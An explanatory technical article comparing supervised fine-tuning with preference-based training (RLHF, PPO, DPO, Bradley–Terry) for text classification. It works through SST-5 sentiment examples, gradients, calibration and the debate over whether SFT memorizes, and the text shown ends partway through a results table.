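# Preference learning from text classification labels, compared with supervised fine-tuning

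## What are labels, preferences and the methods that learn from them?

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed list of classes. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta et al., 2025) lists sentiment analysis, topic classification and emotion detection among its uses; spam filtering is another. Developers usually start from a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. They then train it further on texts that people have labelled with the correct class, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some researchers now also train classifiers on preferences, which record that one text fits a class better than another text does, or that one class fits a text better than another class does.

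The task of grading a sentence from a film review as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive can illustrate nearly everything here. It comes from Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They split 11,855 film-review sentences into 215,154 phrases and had three people judge each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. The judges mostly stopped at a handful of marked points and rarely went to the extremes, so the researchers merged the positions into five classes. Two sentences at different points on the slider can therefore have the same label. The five-class version is called SST-5 and is still a common benchmark.

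Suppose the invented sentence "The plot drags, but the two leads are a pleasure to watch" is labelled "positive". This is an instance label, meaning that it applies to one text without comparing it to another. It is also a hard label, because it names only one class. If two of three judges had chosen "positive" and one "neutral", a soft label could record that split as two thirds "positive" and one third "neutral".

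### Two forms of supervised fine-tuning

The older form of SFT joins a pretrained encoder to a classification head. An encoder such as BERT processes the whole sentence at once, using the words on both sides of each word as context, and turns the sentence into a long list of numbers. The head is a small extra layer that starts from random weights and converts those numbers into one score per class. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) describes this setup as a default in software engineering research. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes such encoders as the standard for text classification, though it argues for a different design.

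Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose the model gives the sentence about the dragging plot these scores:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| negative | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
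| neutral | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| positive | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| very positive | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The model predicts "positive", the class with the highest probability. Its error is usually measured with the cross-entropy loss, which for a hard label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The correct class here is "positive", so the loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45. Had the label been "neutral", the loss would have been 1.45, and had it been "very negative", 4.45. For a soft label, the loss is an average weighted by each class's share of the label. If the label is two thirds "positive" and one third "neutral", the loss is two thirds of 0.45 plus one third of 1.45, or about 0.8. SFT adjusts the weights of the encoder and the head in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the training examples.

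In the newer form of SFT, a language model writes the label as text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) compare the two forms on patent documents in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*. For the newer form, they turn each example into a prompt containing the text, a question about its category and a cue for the answer, then train the model to continue with the right label. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the model now assigns probabilities to all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and the loss for a label is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the model gives "very" a probability of 0.3 as the first token and then "positive" a probability of 0.5, the label "very positive" has a probability of 0.15 and a loss of about 1.9.

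A model that writes freely can give an answer that isn't one of the permitted labels. Yousefiramandi and Cooney prevent this by restricting the output to those labels. In *Koa-decision*, each label is a single token, so the model makes its whole decision in one step.

The same type of language model can be trained with either form of SFT. Yousefiramandi and Cooney fit a classification head to the same sort of model that writes labels in their other experiments. Such a model processes text from left to right, so they use its internal state at the last token, the only one computed from the whole text. Both forms train the model to copy recorded answers. For this reason, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded decisions with no signal about how good the alternatives were.

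### Text pairs and label pairs

A preference is a judgment that one item is better than another for some stated purpose. In classification, the items may be texts or labels, and comparing texts produces quite different training data from comparing labels.

A text pair compares two texts for one label. The sentence about the dragging plot and "A warm, funny film with hardly a dull minute" might both carry the label "positive", yet most readers would call the second more positive. Kim, Shin and Kang (2023), in *Prefer to Classify*, asked paid crowd workers to make this kind of comparison and let them answer that they had no preference. They inferred other preferences from existing annotator votes. If nine out of ten annotators called one sentence positive and six out of ten said so of another, the first counts as preferred. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of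 texts, so a collection of 11,855 sentences contains about 70 million pairs, far more than anyone could pay people to judge. Kim and colleagues collected crowd judgments on 5,000 pairs.

A label pair compares two labels for one text. For the dragging plot, "positive" is a better answer than "neutral", and "neutral" is a better answer than "very negative", although the last two are both wrong. *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the labels for each text. When the correct label in SST-5 is "positive", the order from best to worst is positive, very positive, neutral, negative, very negative. These five labels make ten pairs. Four pairs place the correct label above a wrong one, and the other six rank wrong labels against each other. A program ranked the labels by how close in meaning they are to the correct one, so no person judged the pairs.

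What a preference compares is separate from where it came from. A person could read a sentence and rank the five labels for it, and a program could form text pairs from existing labels by ranking every "very positive" sentence above every "positive" one. The program starts from information already in the dataset, while a new human judgment may add to it.

### Turning preferences into scores

Most of the methods below rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that connects comparisons with scores. Each item has a score, and the chance that item A wins a comparison with item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

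P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. Suppose the warm, funny film has a score of 2.0 for "positive" and the dragging plot has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so under the model about 82 judges in 100 would pick the warm, funny film. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the result, so the formula determines only the gaps between scores, not their absolute level. An equivalent form is exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)), which is the softmax with two candidates.

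Training reverses this calculation, starting from known comparisons and finding scores that fit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines the loss for one comparison as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed winner. If a judge picks the review of the warm, funny film, the loss is 0.20. If the judge picks the review about the dragging plot, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The same loss works for label pairs, where the comparison is between two labels for one review instead of two reviews.

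### RLHF, PPO, GRPO and DPO

The best-known use of preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first use SFT to obtain a model that can do the task at all. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Finally, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the main model to produce higher-scoring answers.

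Xu and colleagues apply this to classification. Their reward model takes a review followed by a statement such as "Prediction: the sentence is positive", and learns to give the highest score to the statement with the correct label. The classifier, called the policy in reinforcement learning, draws a label at random according to its own probabilities and receives that label's score.

A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift into odd behaviour. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Jiang and colleagues write the aim as:

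maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The number β controls the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

Xu and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the last step. PPO trains a value network alongside the classifier to estimate the reward to expect for a given text. Suppose the classifier draws "positive" for the dragging plot, the reward after the penalty is 1.2, and the value network predicted 0.7. The difference of 0.5 is called the advantage. Because it is above zero, PPO makes "positive" more likely for this sentence; if it were below zero, PPO would make "positive" less likely. PPO also limits the size of each step. With a clipping range of 20 per cent, the objective offers no further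 gain once the probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value, which here means from 0.64 to about 0.77.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

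Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes even more parts. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes it as using a single loss on preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. In the format OpenAI requires from customers, a training example consists of a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. For the film review, the two outputs could be "positive" and "neutral". Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the non-preferred one, with both measured against the reference model. As before, β controls how closely the new model keeps to its old behaviour.

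*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by whose answers a method learns from. SFT and the usual form of DPO learn from examples supplied in advance, while the reinforcement learning step of RLHF learns from answers the current model has just produced.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and calibration

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. It can make a poor classifier look better than it is when one class is much more common than the rest. For example, if 60 out of 100 reviews in a test set are "positive", a classifier that answers "positive" every time has an accuracy of 60 per cent.

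Macro-F1 penalizes a classifier more than accuracy does for ignoring rare classes. For the class "positive", precision is the share of the classifier's "positive" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the truly positive reviews that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier that always answers "positive" has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 on that class, so its F1 there is 0.75. Its F1 counts as zero on the four classes it never predicts, so its macro-F1 is 0.75 / 5 = 0.15.

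Neither measure accounts for confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its prediction. For a model with a head, this is the largest softmax probability, which is 0.64 in the table above. For a model that writes its answer, researchers can apply the softmax to only the tokens for the permitted answers, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does for test questions with four options. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right.

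Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier falls short of this. The procedure that Guo and colleagues describe groups the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

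Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, and its predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95. Of these, 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The second bin has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65. Of these, 28 are right, so the accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which many papers print as 11 per cent. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula ignores the direction of a gap.

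A lower ECE is better, but a low ECE does not make a classifier useful. The classifier that answers "positive" to every review would have an ECE of zero on its test set if it gave each answer a confidence of 0.6, which matches its accuracy.

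## Why is supervised fine-tuning said to miss relative preferences?

Xu and colleagues, who introduced ClaHF in May 2026, describe SFT as behaviour cloning because the model imitates annotators' decisions one text at a time. They argue that SFT misses relative preferences because a single correct label gives the model no information about how the other candidates compare. As a result, they say, the model draws unreliable boundaries between classes with similar meanings and becomes overconfident. They add that SFT amplifies the flaws of low-quality data and biased labels, so the model may overfit, fitting the accidents of the training labels instead of learning what the texts mean.

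Xu and colleagues don't make clear which relative preferences SFT is supposed to miss. Their abstract mentions relations "among samples", which suggests pairs of texts, but ClaHF ranks labels for one text at a time. They support most steps of their argument with citations rather than tests. Their experiments compare finished classifiers, so a better score for ClaHF doesn't establish that SFT misses relative preferences.

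### What cross-entropy compares

SFT already compares labels with each other, as the gradient of its loss shows. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes, and training adjusts the model's weights to move each score the opposite way. Write z_k for the score of class k, p_k for its softmax probability and y for the correct class. Then:

loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

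The logarithm of the sum changes with z_k at a rate of exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is just p_k. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So:

gradient for class k = p_k − (1 if k is the correct class, otherwise 0)

In other words, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label, with the label written as a one and four zeros (a one-hot vector). For the sentence about the dragging plot, with the label "positive", it looks like this:

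| Class | Predicted probability | One-hot label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| neutral | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| positive | 0.64 | 1 | −0.36 |
| very positive | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Training pushes the score for "positive" up and all four other scores down, so the gap between the correct label and each wrong one widens. The loss can even be rewritten so that only these gaps appear in it:

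loss = log(1 + sum of exp(z_k − z_y) over the wrong classes k)

With two classes, cross-entropy is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss for the label pair. With five, it covers the four pairs that rank the correct label above a wrong one. The claim that SFT misses relative preferences is therefore wrong for those pairs.

The claim holds for the six pairs of wrong labels. If the model swapped its probabilities for "neutral" and "very negative", the loss on this sentence would still be 0.45. The gradient even weakens the sensible order of these two labels, because it pushes "neutral" down by 0.23 and "very negative" by only 0.01. If the five scores could move freely and this were the only training example, the wrong labels would drift towards a tie.

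Supervised fine-tuning also misses relative preferences between texts, because the loss for a sentence contains only that sentence's scores. Suppose the review of the warm, funny film has a probability of 0.90 for "positive" and the review of the dragging plot has 0.64. Both have the label "positive", so the upward pushes are 0.10 and 0.36, and the gap between their probabilities narrows.

However, a classifier uses the same weights for every sentence, and the training set also includes complaints about slow plots labeled "neutral" or "negative". From these, a model can learn that a mixed review is closer to neutral than a glowing one is, even though no single label records this. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the order a model learns this way.

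Xu and colleagues also give too little support for the claim that missing the order of the labels leads to poor class boundaries. A prediction is correct whenever the right label has the top score, regardless of how the other labels are ordered. Learning that "neutral" ranks above "very negative" for the dragging plot therefore can't directly correct the prediction for that sentence. It could only help by changing the shared weights in a way that improves predictions for other sentences, which may happen but doesn't follow from the argument.

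### What unlimited data would recover

Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, is one. Suppose that people who read a certain sentence choose the five labels in proportions q, and the model predicts p. The average loss over many readers is:

average loss = −sum of q_k log p_k = entropy of q + KL(q, p)

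The entropy measures how much the readers disagree, and the model can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when p equals q. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and successful training, SFT would therefore learn the true label distribution for every text.

That distribution contains the relative preferences that the labels can express. The preferred of two labels for a text is the one with the larger share. Two texts can be compared for "positive" by which has the larger share of "positive" labels, as Kim and colleagues did when they inferred preferences from votes. The distribution misses differences that the labels are too coarse to express. If every reader would call two reviews "positive", their label distributions are identical, although the same readers might agree that one is warmer.

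So the form of the loss is not where the information goes missing. It goes missing because datasets are finite and usually keep one hard label per text. Take the earlier pair of sentences, with nine and six votes out of ten for "positive", and treat every other vote as "not positive":

| Votes for "positive" | Majority label | Probability with the lowest loss on the majority label | Probability with the lowest loss on the votes |
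|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | positive | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 of 10 | positive | 1 | 0.6 |

If the dataset keeps the votes as soft labels, ordinary cross-entropy preserves the difference between the sentences. For the contested sentence, the loss is 0.67 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.98 for a prediction of 0.9. Under the majority label, the losses are 0.51 and 0.11, so training favours the more confident prediction.

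More data doesn't always fix this. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each text, about 60 per cent of a large collection of similarly contested sentences will be labelled "positive", and the model can learn a probability of 0.6. Majority voting removes this information about how annotators split. If 60 per cent of people call a sentence positive, panels of 101 annotators would label it "positive" about 98 times in 100. The model would then learn a probability of about 0.98, which is correct for the majority label but a poor guide to what individual readers think.

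Overfitting adds to the problem. For a hard label, the gradient on the correct score is p_y − 1, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so more training can always lower the loss a little by moving the scores further apart. Doubling all five scores for the dragging plot example raises the probability of "positive" from 0.64 to 0.86 and cuts the loss from 0.45 to 0.15, but doesn't change the ranking of the labels. Xu and colleagues trained each model for ten epochs, so on SST-5 the same 8,544 training sentences passed through the model ten times, with the same single label each time.

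This could plausibly lead to overconfidence, but it doesn't result from a lack of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness: if one judge compares two reviews once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Xu and colleagues dismiss label smoothing, which moves a small share of each hard label to the other classes, because it still treats labels as independent signals. They are right that it does, but label smoothing also stops the class scores from growing apart without limit, since its loss is lowest at a probability below one.

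### Is choosing a label behaviour cloning?

Behaviour cloning has a poor reputation in robotics and game playing because one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that an imitator's actions affect the situations it meets next. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of an expert driver. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it faces a situation the expert never had to deal with, so it is more likely to steer badly again and drift further.

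Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the imitator then gets every later step wrong too, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives the expected total. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, that total is about 37 mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound.

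A classifier that labels a film review takes one step, so T = 1 and the expected number of mistakes is ε, the ordinary error rate. The label for one review has no effect on which review comes next, so errors can't compound as they do in behaviour cloning. Jiang and colleagues warn that SFT shares this problem, but they are discussing language models that generate whole answers.

The warning does apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Zhao and colleagues describe text generation as a sequence of actions, in which each token becomes part of the context for the next. If the model begins by misreading "drags" as praise, everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake, possibly for several hundred tokens before the label.

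Even then, behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty when it uses log loss, as SFT does. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent this expert and uses the same policy at every step. The quadratic penalty can return when the expert's choices vary, as people's written reasoning surely does. In their experiments on language generation, sequence length made little difference overall, though the results were less clear-cut than in a walking simulation.

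The best-known remedy for compounding errors also works without preferences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let the imitator act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and train it to imitate the single correct answer for each situation in the enlarged dataset.

Behaviour cloning also leaves out how good the alternatives were, and this part of the analogy is closer to Xu and colleagues' point. A recording of a left turn doesn't show whether driving straight on would have been almost as good or fatal. But when accuracy is the goal, a hard label gives the correct answer a value of 1 and each of the other four a value of 0. Xu and colleagues also object that SFT does not explore the space of decisions, but with five labels there is little to explore. The SFT gradient adjusts all five scores at every step, whereas PPO samples one label and learns from the reward for that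 one.

Supervised fine-tuning on hard labels misses relative preferences only if some mistakes are worse than others. For example, a film studio might mind a positive review being labeled "very negative" much more than one being labeled "neutral", and a hard label doesn't record that difference.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Xu and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that SFT is behaviour cloning. The paper's title has become a slogan, but its experiments are about arithmetic and navigation.

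Chu and colleagues started with a language model that can also process images, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and gave it some initial SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, with compass directions in training and words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the colour of the cards or the city. The results, in per cent, were as follows:

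| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

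SFT made the model worse in every row and reinforcement learning made it better, but the gains on new card values are small and the city test has only 18 routes. The card game also required SFT, because without it the model rambled so much that reinforcement learning did not improve it. To test whether the training data caused the failure, Chu and colleagues repeated SFT on the card game with examples that included failed attempts and corrections. The model still failed under the new rule, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself.

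In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues replied that the fault lay in the prompts. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can do perfectly well in training without using it. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the simplest version of their Sokoban training, the model learned from 3,981 examples to name one of four moves when shown a board. The test renamed the moves, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down.

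A Qwen model trained in this way solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then showed it the new names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93 per cent. It had learned to play but was ignoring the instructions. Replacing the names of the moves with random words in each training example largely solved the problem:

| Training of the Qwen model | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols |
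|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The reply is less decisive on the card game. When face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the change that Chu and colleagues tested, varied prompts raised the Qwen model's success rate only from 0.06 to 0.07. Adding worked reasoning to the varied prompts raised it to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying what reinforcement learning had found. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these tests, which inflates the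 results for every method.

Later work on reasoning has weakened the slogan further. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some apparent failures came from stopping training too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 worked maths solutions. Its scores in other subjects often fell at first and then recovered, and after eight epochs its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent. Training on low-quality solutions instead lowered that score to 38.4 per cent.

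Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that the usual comparison uses eight attempted solutions per problem for reinforcement learning and only one for SFT. When they gave SFT as many attempts, about 138,000, it did as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. When 90 per cent of the attempts came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model, SFT did better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (February 2026) also focuses on the training data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap in models that handle images.

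Little of this carries over to text classification. Chu, Lin, Hou and their colleagues rewarded correct answers and used no preferences, so even a clear win for reinforcement learning would not show that a model needs to know which of two answers is better. Some of the mechanisms also have no counterpart in classification. Hou and colleagues included about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers in their SFT data, and this helped, perhaps because a failed solution can still contain correct steps. A classification label has no steps, so a wrong one could not help in this way.

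The failures Chu and colleagues reported also appeared after a change between training and test, but Xu and colleagues evaluated ClaHF on standard test sets, where the labels mean the same as in training. The closest match in these experiments is the Sokoban model that learned only to name a move, and it solved nearly every puzzle with the original names.

The failure with new names is still relevant to language models that read a list of classes in the prompt. If the list never changes in training, such a model may keep answering "positive" after a user has renamed the classes A to E. The Sokoban results suggest that varying the names during SFT could prevent this without preference data. A classifier with a classification head doesn't have this problem, because its input doesn't include class names.

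## Can preferences made from labels hold anything the labels do not?

ClaHF makes its rankings from the labels alone, so every sentence labelled "positive" gets the same ranking of the five labels. The sentence's own label is always at the top of its ranking. The 8,544 rankings for the SST-5 training sentences therefore contain exactly the same information about those sentences as the 8,544 labels.

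A person who ranked all five labels for each sentence could record more than a single label does. Five labels have 120 possible orders, so a ranking can hold up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, whereas a single label can hold at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The program uses only five of these orders, so its rankings can't hold more than about 2.3 bits either.

Text pairs made from grades have the same limit. A program that makes them uses only the two labels and the order of the grades, so it has no basis for ranking the warm, funny film above the dragging plot.

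These are cases of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. Write T for how readers judge a text, Y for its label and R for the preferences that a program computes from Y. Then:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the theorem for observations and background information together. Processing them can't add to the information they jointly contain about an unknown mechanism. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the theorem to RLHF. Information can only be lost between the raw data and the reward model, and sampling answers from the policy creates none.

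The theorem doesn't put the same limit on the crowd judgments and vote records that Kim and colleagues used, because neither comes from the majority label.

A ceiling on information doesn't rule out better results from preferences made from labels. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* points out, it doesn't show which procedure will find a useful pattern. A model trained on a finite dataset rarely extracts everything in it, and another loss may extract more from the same labels. The rule that makes the preferences may also contain knowledge about the classes, or preference training may include text that SFT doesn't.

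*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggests that the training procedure could matter because, for some problems, learning to score answers may be easier than learning to produce them. That is plausible for long texts. But with five labels, a reward model that can score all of them is already a classifier, since its prediction is the label with the highest score.

### Two classes and three

The match between cross-entropy and the Bradley–Terry loss for two classes takes one line to prove. Let c be the score of the correct label and w the score of the wrong one. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(c) gives:

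probability of the correct label = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − w))) = σ(c − w)

Taking the negative logarithm of both ends gives cross-entropy on the left and the Bradley–Terry loss on the right. If the scores are 2 and 1, both losses are 0.313. The two losses are equal for all scores, so their gradients are equal too. Two copies of a model, one trained with each loss, would therefore stay identical throughout training if they started from the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order.

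Five of the eight datasets that Xu and colleagues used have two classes. They cover positive and negative film reviews, grammatical acceptability, paraphrases, vulnerable code and duplicated code. ClaHF's ranking loss reduces to the formula above on all five, yet Xu and colleagues report improvements on them too. Comparing labels can't explain these improvements, so they must come from another part of the procedure, such as the extra training or the text given to the reward model.

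A third class makes it possible to rank wrong labels against each other. Suppose the correct label is "positive" and a model gives "positive", "neutral" and "negative" the scores 2, 1 and 0. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−1 + e^−2), or 0.408. The loss for ranking "positive" above "neutral" is log(1 + e^−1), or 0.313, and the loss for ranking it above "negative" is log(1 + e^−2), or 0.127. Their mean is 0.220. The table shows what happens when the two wrong labels swap scores:

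| Loss | "Neutral" 1, "negative" 0 | "Neutral" 0, "negative" 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Mean of the two pairs with the correct label | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| "Neutral" above "negative" | 0.313 | 1.313 |

Only the last loss depends on the order of the wrong labels. ClaHF includes such a term with a weight of 0.2, which would raise its total loss in this example from 0.24 to 0.44.

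With unlimited data, the pair loss and cross-entropy would lead to the same probabilities, although the first two rows contain different numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of readers call a sentence positive, 30 per cent neutral and 10 per cent negative. Readers choose "positive" twice as often as "neutral", so the pair loss is lowest when the gap between those scores is log 2. They choose "neutral" three times as often as "negative", so that gap should be log 3. Softmax turns these gaps into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which also minimise cross-entropy. With limited data, the two losses weight mistakes differently, so the trained models may differ a little.

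### Classification as a set of comparisons

Turning a label into comparisons is a much older idea than RLHF. In *Constraint Classification for Multiclass Classification and Ranking*, Har-Peled, Roth and Zimak (2002) rewrote each class label as a list of constraints. With three grades, the label "neutral" becomes "neutral before negative" and "neutral before positive". They showed that the same format covers full rankings and texts with several correct labels.

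Har-Peled and colleagues' method gives each class its own list of weights and scores the class by the weighted sum of the text's features. A constraint such as "neutral before positive" then requires the score for "neutral" minus the score for "positive" to be above zero. They turned each constraint into an example for an ordinary two-class learner. They copied the features into the slot for "neutral", put the same features with a minus sign into the slot for "positive", and filled the other slots with zeros. If any set of weights satisfies all the constraints, the perceptron, a simple algorithm, will find one.

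The usual method at the time, one-versus-all, trained a separate classifier for each class and could fail on problems that this method solves. Suppose a single feature x runs from −1 for the harshest reviews to 1 for the warmest, with neutral reviews in the middle. No single cut-off separates the neutral reviews from all the others, so a separate classifier for "neutral" can't identify them. Joint scores can. If the score is −x for "negative", 0.5 for "neutral" and x for "positive", then "neutral" has the highest score whenever x is between −0.5 and 0.5.

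Har-Peled and colleagues found that their method did better than one-versus-all on standard benchmarks and synthetic data, but not on language data. For example, the two methods did not differ significantly on part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on), with about 50 tags and three million examples. They had expected higher accuracy and conjectured that language problems happen to suit one-versus-all.

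Their results show that comparing class scores can help even when all the comparisons come from labels. But softmax cross-entropy already compares those scores, so SFT has this advantage without preference data.

In *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2003) trained a separate model for every pair of labels, which makes ten models for five grades. For a new example, each model votes for one of its two labels, and the votes determine the ranking. A sentence labelled "positive" provides training examples only for the models that involve "positive", so it does not train the model for "neutral" against "very negative".

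In a later paper, Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2008), in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, proved that this kind of voting is optimal in one sense. Each model now splits its vote according to its probabilities. If these probabilities are correct, sorting the labels by their vote totals gives the smallest expected squared error in their positions. The main step is a formula for the average position of a label when there are k labels:

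average position of label i = k − sum of P(i preferred to j) over all other labels j

The sum is the label's vote total, so the label with the most votes has the best average position.

The best ranking in this sense can put the wrong label first. Suppose 60 per cent of readers rank the labels for a sentence as positive, neutral, negative, and 40 per cent as neutral, negative, positive. "Positive" beats each of the other labels with probability 0.6, so it gets 1.2 votes. "Neutral" gets 0.4 votes against "positive" and a full vote against "negative", for a total of 1.4. Voting therefore puts "neutral" first, although a classifier would be right more often if it answered "positive". Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that a label can win every comparison and still lose the vote, and that this matters for classification.

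Five of their test datasets had class labels but no rankings, so they trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, on the labels and ranked the classes for each example by the classifier's probabilities. Unlike ClaHF's rankings, these vary between examples with the same label, because the classifier also uses each example's features, but they contain no new human judgment. Their models put the correct class first in 95 per cent of cases on one dataset and 51 per cent on another, compared with 93 and 43 per cent for constraint classification. Both methods learned from the rankings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rankings were better than the original labels.

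### What is the order of the wrong labels worth?

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier did compare full rankings with top labels, using synthetic data in which they knew the true order. In their simulation, an agent chooses among several actions without knowing which of ten states the world is in. The input is the probability of each state, and the correct ranking sorts the actions by their expected benefit. They trained on 1,000 examples and measured how often the models chose the wrong action as the best. The results, in per cent, were as follows:

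| Number of actions | All pairs | Only pairs with the best action | Only pairs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 32.3 |

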